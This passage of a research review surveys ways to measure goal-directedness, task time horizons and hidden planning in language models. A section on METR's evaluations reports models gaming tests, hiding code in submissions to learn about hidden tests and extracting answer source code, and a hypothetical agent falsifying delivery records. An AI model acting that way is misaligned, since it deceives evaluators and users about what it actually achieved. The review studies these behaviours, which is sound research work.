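2. Add to each true height an error drawn from the model's own errors in the measuring test.
3. Stack the two blocks that now look tallest, and record the true height of the tower.

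The average over 10,000 simulations gives R_attainable. If the model's errors are large enough to make an 8 cm block look taller than a 9 cm one, the simulated builder makes the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't lower the model's score.

The other tasks require different abilities. In one, the model is given the block heights and has to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. The separate tests for this task measure how many arrangements the model can list, how accurately it calculates their heights and whether it picks the best one. In a harder version, the model also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces its own and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage interrupts the work. The hardest version also hides the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

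Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores near enough to 1 that the researchers couldn't rule out that these models were fully using their abilities.

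The shortfall often came from too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built its towers without taking any more. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block in the game. The longer text of the larger task didn't explain the drop.

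Goal-directedness also differed from performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes when they built their chosen towers despite the interruptions, but they scored very high on goal-directedness because they made similar mistakes when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up.

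The researchers added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions that either told it to "really go for it" or suggested that its answer didn't matter. The encouraging line raised its performance and the discouraging line lowered it, mostly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its towers stayed well below the height its measuring skill allowed.

Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but left them out because the models often invented the environment's replies. A model that makes up its own measurements is no longer working with the blocks in the test, so systematic comparison is difficult. Their omission is a serious gap now that reasoning models are standard, and all eight models in the study are far behind current ones.

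The method also assumes that a short test draws out a model's full ability. If a model also performs below its ability on that test, R_attainable comes out too low and the model looks more goal-directed than it is. A low score might also reflect difficulty combining the parts of the task rather than weak goal-directedness. The logs are mostly evidence against that explanation, because the models nearly always identified measuring as the first step, although they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which might make a model stop measuring early even if it had correctly worked out what the task required.

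### Mistakes that fit a wrong picture of the task

A model can also fail because it has misread its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested this possibility on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to dense walls. An attempt failed if the model had not reached the goal after one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route.

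The share of moves on a shortest route fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 67% in the densest mazes. The researchers then altered the mazes without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, and exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on a familiar orientation or layout.

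A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every attempt. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Another maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts with the key present and 76% without it, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only about 100 pairs of attempts.

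The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A habit of collecting keys would explain why the model performed perfectly when there was a door and took detours when there wasn't. It took detours in only a minority of cases, so it usually followed the stated goal.

The researchers trained probes to test whether the model made wrong moves because it represented the maze incorrectly. A probe is a small network trained to predict a particular fact from another model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. The probes used the activations from just before the model began its written reasoning to classify each square as wall, open floor, goal or agent. The best probes classified about 70% of squares correctly. On one grid size, the better probe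 reached 76% and a simpler linear probe reached 39%. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were usually within two squares of their true positions, but the decoded walls were much less clear.

The best moves were then computed for the decoded maze as if it were the real one. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves in the decoded maze, and 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. Some apparent failures may therefore have been sensible steps toward a goal that the model had placed slightly wrongly. But the model's moves matched the best moves in the real maze more often, about 87% of the time. In a fairly open maze, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so a good share of the mistakes would count as right even in an unrelated maze.

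The researchers also used other probes to try to decode the model's next ten moves at once. The best probe got the next move right 66% of the time from activations after the written reasoning, compared with 42% from activations before it. The earlier activations were slightly better for predicting all of the first five moves correctly, at about 7%. Random guessing would do this 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a route across a grid often repeats the same move. The map of the maze also became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the overall layout toward the next move.

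A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the chosen move. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. So the decoded maps and plans fit the model's behaviour, but the study doesn't establish that they cause it.

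### Influence measured across many goals

Both studies require a goal and a way to tell good moves from bad ones. Song and colleagues avoid both requirements by using empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions reveal about later states. Suppose an agent driving a truck is equally likely to take the road to the warehouse or the road to the depot, and the truck always ends up where the road leads. Knowing which road the agent took raises the probability of the truck's later position from 1/2 to 1, so the action carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information about that position.

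If the agent always takes the road to the depot because every package goes there, its choice is certain in advance and observing it gives us no new information. Its empowerment at that junction is therefore 0, even if every delivery succeeds. This means the measure can miss reliable pursuit of one fixed goal. It works better across attempts with different goals, where a capable agent heads for different places. Song and colleagues collected attempts of this kind, though their calculation doesn't use the goals themselves.

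The EELMA program estimates empowerment by training a network to pick out the true later state from a mix that includes states from other attempts. The network does this once with the agent's action and once without, and the difference in how well it does gives the estimate. In a simple grid game, an agent confined by boxes to two squares had very low empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes aside had the most.

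In theory, empowerment is connected with ability because higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward if rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. Real requests are far from evenly spread, so Song and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between empowerment and reward on web-browsing tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On three groups of tasks it was between 0.83 and 0.94, though they compared only four models. On a fourth group, shopping tasks, there was no clear relation. Agents there could already move around the site well, and may have failed because they had to reason about prices. Over all the web tasks, the correlation was only 0.39.

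That was still better than simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visits, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16. In customer-service tasks, weaker models tried a wider variety of commands, so counting different commands ranked the models in nearly reverse order. Empowerment partly avoids this problem because an action increases it only if the action makes the later state more predictable.

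The jump in empowerment at login came from an experiment in which agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could manage an online shop. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could see its previous step, and it never logged in without that memory. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which is negative because of the approximation. Nothing in the task rewarded logging in for its own sake. More options don't always help an agent reach its goal. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

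### Ability measured by the length of a task

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task with a definite goal can be before a model usually fails. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

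METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks, it relies on expert estimates instead. Then it gives each model tools and an agent loop and runs it six times on each of more than 100 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the last step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. For a task of length t, the fitted curve can be written

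P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of only about 35 seconds. METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks and much shorter ones, so the 35-second figure only illustrates how strongly the horizon depends on the required success rate.

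A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long they work alone. The success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures could come from missing skills or from a habit of giving up at the same point. A task counts as long only if its steps depend on one another, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

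Ziegler and the other METR researchers found that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 2 hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates for single models are uncertain. For example, METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

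The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers were already training models to do.

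By 2026 the tasks were also becoming too easy for the models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and Understanding AI explains that without failures on the hardest tasks, there is little evidence for setting an upper limit. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest value second-hand, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a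 working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### Three horizons for one model

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent loop. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

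| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can give very different results depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two as instructed, cheats on four and fails on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the cheating attempts are excluded. For a strong model, the longest tasks have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%, so a change in the success rate on those tasks can move the horizon a long way.

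If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving out the cheating attempts makes the horizon too high, because the remaining attempts come from easier cases. Leaving them out also gave METR no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure could make the horizon too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR didn't consider any of the results robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far beyond its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

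The disagreement comes from the preference ordering. Cheating counts as success if the top-ranked outcome is "the submission passes", but as failure if it is "the task is solved within the rules". A model that breaks into the hidden tests has steered the outcome very effectively, but toward something the user didn't request. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the task can change how often a model cheats, so even the standard rule doesn't measure ability alone. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, reports a smaller gap of the same kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, which scored 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits included.

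METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes plans to study whether models are likely to take catastrophic actions in practice, as distinct from whether they could.

### Goals that a program can't check

Most of METR's original tasks have instructions complete enough for a newcomer to follow and results that software can score, but much real work has neither. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* notes that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a software benchmark, because the code was of poor quality or broke conventions. A model can therefore pass the tests without producing a usable change.

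The November update includes work requiring judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The weak results that Newsroom America reports fit the outcome-training view, since software can't easily check such work. But designing a good evaluation may also be harder than the coding tasks.

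OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks from the company's own research that agents completed alone. Between March and October 2026, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

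A curve of METR's form through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The gap does look large, but part of it arises because METR's times are for people new to the task, and an experienced employee who knows the codebase can get more done in two hours. The evidence that the gap is growing is less clear. The same rough calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the 50% point would have doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still fast, and two points on a curve can't support a precise comparison. Naam relies on the stricter 80% success rate, at which OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly.

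A dishonest delivery agent would affect each measure differently. Suppose the agent gains access to the depot's records and marks a package as delivered while the truck is still parked. If the test checks only the records, the agent's horizon and its return in Everitt and colleagues' formula both go up. Its empowerment may rise because it can now change the records, whether or not it does. Probes might show whether the agent represents the truck's real position, but they wouldn't show that this representation caused it to falsify the record.

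| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-adjusted goal-directedness (Everitt and colleagues) | How much of its measured ability a model uses toward a given goal | Ability that the model also leaves unused in the separate tests; tasks that don't divide into parts |
| Behaviour combined with probes (grid-world study) | Whether mistakes fit an inaccurate internal picture of the task | Whether that picture causes the behaviour; tasks where nobody can compute the best move |
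| Empowerment (Song and colleagues) | How much an agent's actions affect later states, without naming a goal | Whether the effects serve the task; reliable pursuit of one fixed goal |
| Time horizon (METR) | The length of well-specified tasks that a model and its agent loop can complete | The difference between inability and unused ability; work that software can't score |

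## Whether language models plan ahead without writing the plan down

Scores in bits and time horizons don't show whether a model is searching or following a habit, so researchers have looked for plans in models' activations. They mostly use small writing tasks, such as rhyming couplets, in which a later word limits the words before it. If models can plan without writing the plan down, people who read only the written reasoning could miss part of what a model is going to do.

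### What a readable future word shows

Probes trained to predict a word that a model has not written yet often succeed, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this success is not evidence of planning. Their example is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has reached 4, a probe could predict that 10 will come three numbers later. But the model needs only a rule for the next number, and nothing it does at 4 depends on the 10.

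Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. Forward planning requires that an internal representation of a future word or concept causes the model to produce it later. Backward planning requires that the same representation causes the model to write text that prepares for it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", which would meet the forward planning condition. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital's name, so the model probably doesn't meet the backward planning condition.

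The researchers also tested how much a successful probe can mislead. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe used activations from the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. In Llama-3 8B it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced those activations, in all layers at once, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change.

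The replacement left the activations at earlier words untouched, so the model may have kept a plan there. Still, the information the probe found at the end of the prompt mostly did not determine the animal. The stories also showed little preparation. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

### Preparing for later words or leaving useful traces

Pretraining can shape a model's activations at one token so that they help it predict a later one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible explanations for this. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the result happens to be useful later too.

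For example, a model would be pre-caching if it computed a truck's fuel consumption while writing the departure time only because a later line of the schedule would need the figure. A breadcrumb would be a representation of the truck's size that the model uses to choose the next word and that a later fuel calculation also draws on.

To separate pre-caching from the incidental reuse of earlier computations, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which blocks the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier computations. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to help predict later words. The increase in prediction error over an ordinarily trained model measures how much pre-caching helped.

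They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The model receives random numbers x₁, x₂, … and usually has to repeat the current one. With probability p, it must instead combine the previous ten:

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but computing each one when its number arrives is easy. Ordinary transformers learned the easier method. When p was 0.3, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. They also stored the sines when p was 0.01, although each sine then had only about a 10% chance of being useful.

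Ordinary text gave much weaker evidence of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch, and the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use anything from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text was therefore available without pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. However, these models had already had ordinary pretraining, so the comparison covers only further training.

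Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, examined individual features, which are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. They also trained a simple map to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. The map relied less on features that mainly affected later tokens than on features that mainly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and against implicit planning.

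The result describes typical text, where a model seldom needs a plan, so planning in the few places that require it could easily go undetected. Rofin and colleagues found that features with unusually large effects on later tokens more often concerned code and other formal structure, which may be such places. In tiny models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, although the models still learned simple grammar.

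Pre-caching also differs from planning. A model can store a sine in case it is needed without having a goal, while a breadcrumb can be part of a plan. If a representation of "accountant" makes a model write "an" now and "accountant" next, it helps with the next token, so myopic training could produce it too. A small gap between ordinary and myopic training is therefore weak evidence against plans that immediately affect the next word. It is better evidence against plans that the model would have to hold for some time before using.

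### A couplet written toward its last word

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported causal evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the break between the lines. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers had expected the model to choose words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

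Those features also affected the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". This helped the model write words that led to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote different words leading to another rhyme, "habit". The representation therefore influenced both the last word and the words before it, as Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions require.

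The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lead naturally to their last words. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words don't lead to "green".

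Neither inserted word rhymes with "light", so the insertion overrode the model's task. The experiment shows that such a representation can control a line, but not how often the model forms one on its own. The suppression experiment is better evidence of the model's normal behaviour because it removed a representation the model had already formed. But it covers only one couplet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed all its training, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining contributed and how much later stages did.

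### Small plans that become more common with size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that represent part of each layer's computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then trace which features activate which others, or change a feature and see how the model's output changes.

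In the simplest task, models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the word that requires it. Of the 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 required "an". The two smallest models always answered "a". Recall, the share of "an" cases a model got right, rose through the 4B and 8B models, but only the 14B model, the largest of the five, exceeded 0.8.

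A second task showed that the smaller models could work out a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. Told that four of five dogs had left, a model had to continue "Now there" with "is 1" rather than "are 1". Even small models could do the subtraction, but they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion parameters or more chose the right verb every time.

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". To test whether this connection mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in cases the models had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely. They also raised the features to five times their usual activation in cases the models had answered wrongly, which made "an" much more likely. Boosting worked in the 4B and 8B models too, although they often failed without it. Neither change had much effect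 where the answer was "a", probably because "a" is the default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature happens to resemble the model's internal direction for "an" and so directly raises the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, which left the planning features with only their direct effects. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1". That seems right, though in both tasks the planned word is only one word after the word it influences.

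The ability also varied across languages. In Spanish, where a noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, no model reached a recall above 0.6 for "la". Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features there, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, numbers need a measure word that depends on the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten examples, replacing the planning features with those of another noun produced the expected measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the most successful model. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn separate mechanisms for separate tasks rather than one general way to plan.

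These five models had received further training after pretraining. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, which did slightly better on "an" but much worse on "is", even though they could do the subtraction. The result for "an" suggests that text prediction alone can teach a model to let a later word determine an earlier one, as the prediction view implies. The result for "is" suggests that later training can add this ability where pretraining didn't produce it. But Hanna and Ameisen compared only the base versions' answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the base versions used the same internal mechanism as the further-trained models.

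#### Rhymes without preparation

The researchers next generated 985 first lines of couplets with Qwen-3 32B and had each model write a second line. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time. Its features showed that its method needs little planning, because the rhyme has little influence on how the second line starts. Near the end, features that detect that the line is about to finish cause the model to look back at the first line and copy the sound it has to match. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, models rhymed more than two tokens too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

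Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features controlled the later word. The wording before the rhyme also changed. To test whether this new wording prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and new lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to reach that rhyme from the new line than from the original. The results show forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

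The test may partly explain the difference from the rabbit couplet. Many words rhyme with "stayed", and a line can often end with one of them without preparation, whereas "rabbit" needs a sentence about an animal. A model that chooses only the sound in advance has less to prepare than one that chooses the word.

In a few couplets, the 14B model had features for a particular upcoming word. Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued fragments of children's stories. Activating the feature for "night" changed a sentence about a girl following a cat to say that she saw a cat "in the night", and activating the one for "dream" led a model to write that a boy "had a recurring dream". Larger models were more likely both to produce the chosen word and to adapt the preceding words to it. But even with the 14B model, at most 10% of outputs were coherent and contained the word with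 the preceding words adapted to it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so pretraining favours easier ways of reducing error first. Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to plan, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzles, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given that word before it has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen think reward training might increase that pressure, which would support the outcome-training view, but they didn't test this.

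### Rhymes that are readable but unused

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) compared what probes can read from models with what the models use, in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. As a control, Ma and Rui used probes to predict future tokens in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better.

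This advantage mostly appeared in larger models. Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the new line. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only each family's largest model had a clear gap. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Based on the probes alone, models in all three families appear to start planning as they get larger.

To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced activations in one prompt with those from another. For example, one first line ended in "fright" and the other in "fear". If a replacement in the "fright" prompt makes the model end its line with "appear", the replaced activations carry information that the model uses to choose the rhyme. They tried this at the last word of the first line and at the line break. When they replaced all layers at once, the rhyme changed to the other prompt's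 this often:

| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. Replacing activations one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme in early layers and that the line break took over at around layer 30 of 62. The line break's effect peaked at 63%, and five attention heads, the components that copy information from one position to another, accounted for about 90% of it. The other models could retrieve the sound from "fright" whenever it was needed, so the readable rhyme at the line break may have been a by-product of reading the line.

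The Qwen3 result fits Hanna and Ameisen's steering experiment, which also worked at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui report a similar finding from *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters kept the controlling information at the last word. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B look like exceptions. Size alone doesn't explain them, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Nobody has established which difference in architecture or training explains them.

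The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. A separate method, which added the average difference between two rhyme schemes to the activations, gave the same contrast between the three largest models. But Ma and Rui tested whether the rhyme changed, not whether the model chose the words before it to prepare for the new rhyme. Their experiment therefore supports forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but doesn't show whether the model plans backward. Knowing where the controlling information is located doesn't settle that question either, since a model could in principle prepare its line by going back to the last word each time.

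### Look-ahead in networks trained on games and puzzles

Interest in hidden plans began partly with games, where future states are easier to define. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. The finding supports Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that training can produce a network that considers future moves. It doesn't show that pretraining on text does the same, because a chess network's task is to choose good moves.

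Othello provides a closer parallel to text prediction. Researchers trained transformers to predict legal moves from records of games and found that the models' activations represented the board. Changing that representation changed the predicted moves. Rofin and colleagues later trained such a model on randomly generated games. Squares that affected the next legal move were easier to read from its activations than other squares, which were still readable. The board representation is a world model and not a plan. Players who move at random have no strategy, so predicting their moves requires keeping track of the board but not working out how to win.

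How far models look ahead also seems to depend on what the training text requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports on models that learned synthetic tasks. When they generated strings from an artificial grammar, their activations mainly contained information about the next few tokens. When they had to find a path, the activations contained a comparatively large amount of information about much later tokens. The study measured statistical information, so the objection about 0, 2, 4, 6 applies here too.

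### From words to events

The best-supported plans in language models are short. The planned word "accountant" influences the word immediately before it, and "rabbit" influences a line of seven words. In both cases, the model itself writes everything between the plan and its result. To get a package to the depot, a model would have to predict how each action changes the positions of the truck and package, compare alternatives, and allow for events it doesn't control. Choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" involves a small comparison of alternatives, but no prediction about the world outside the sentence.

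Researchers could apply Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions to a delivery problem. Suppose a model recommends collecting the two northern packages first because the truck would otherwise run out of fuel on its last trip. Researchers could look for a representation of that shortage before the model writes its first instruction, suppress it, and see whether the model now sends the truck to the nearest package. If it did, the model's prediction of the shortage would have caused its choice of where to send the truck first. This is harder than tracing "an", because many sentences can express the same recommendation. Hanna and Ameisen think researchers could trace the causes of a general action, such as making a particular suggestion, but say that few have tried.

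The choice of models also limits the evidence. Hanna and Ameisen traced features in models of up to 14 billion parameters, because larger open models mostly lack transcoders, and found that these models struggled with complex planning tasks. The weak results therefore can't rule out longer latent plans in the much more capable systems of late 2026, and the improvement with size gives some reason to look for them. But that improvement doesn't predict that larger models will form such plans, because the models got better at a few short word tasks without acquiring a general method.

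## Whether planning skill carries over to unfamiliar and larger problems

The latent plans that researchers have traced inside models span only a few words. Reasoning models can also write out long plans, and a program can check every step if the problem has exact rules. Researchers have used such problems to test planning on a much larger scale.

A model that solves one delivery problem may fail on others, which can differ from it in four ways. They can use new names, such as "qx4" for the truck. They can be new instances, with the same rules but different starting positions and goals. They can be larger, with 40 packages instead of four. Or they can be new kinds of problem, with rules the model hasn't seen, such as roads that close without warning. Memorised plans fail on new instances. The delivery habit described earlier works on new instances and perhaps with new names, but not with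 new rules. A general planner should handle all four differences, as far as its computing power allows.

### Problems with exact rules

A formal planning problem consists of possible facts, actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "the truck is at the depot". In the notation that Valmeekam and colleagues use, each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before the agent can perform it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). Performing a in state s leads to the state

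s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

If s contains every precondition, the formula removes the deleted facts from s and puts in the added ones. For example, driving from the depot to the warehouse requires the fact "truck at depot", deletes it and adds "truck at warehouse". A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before that action and the final state contains every goal fact.

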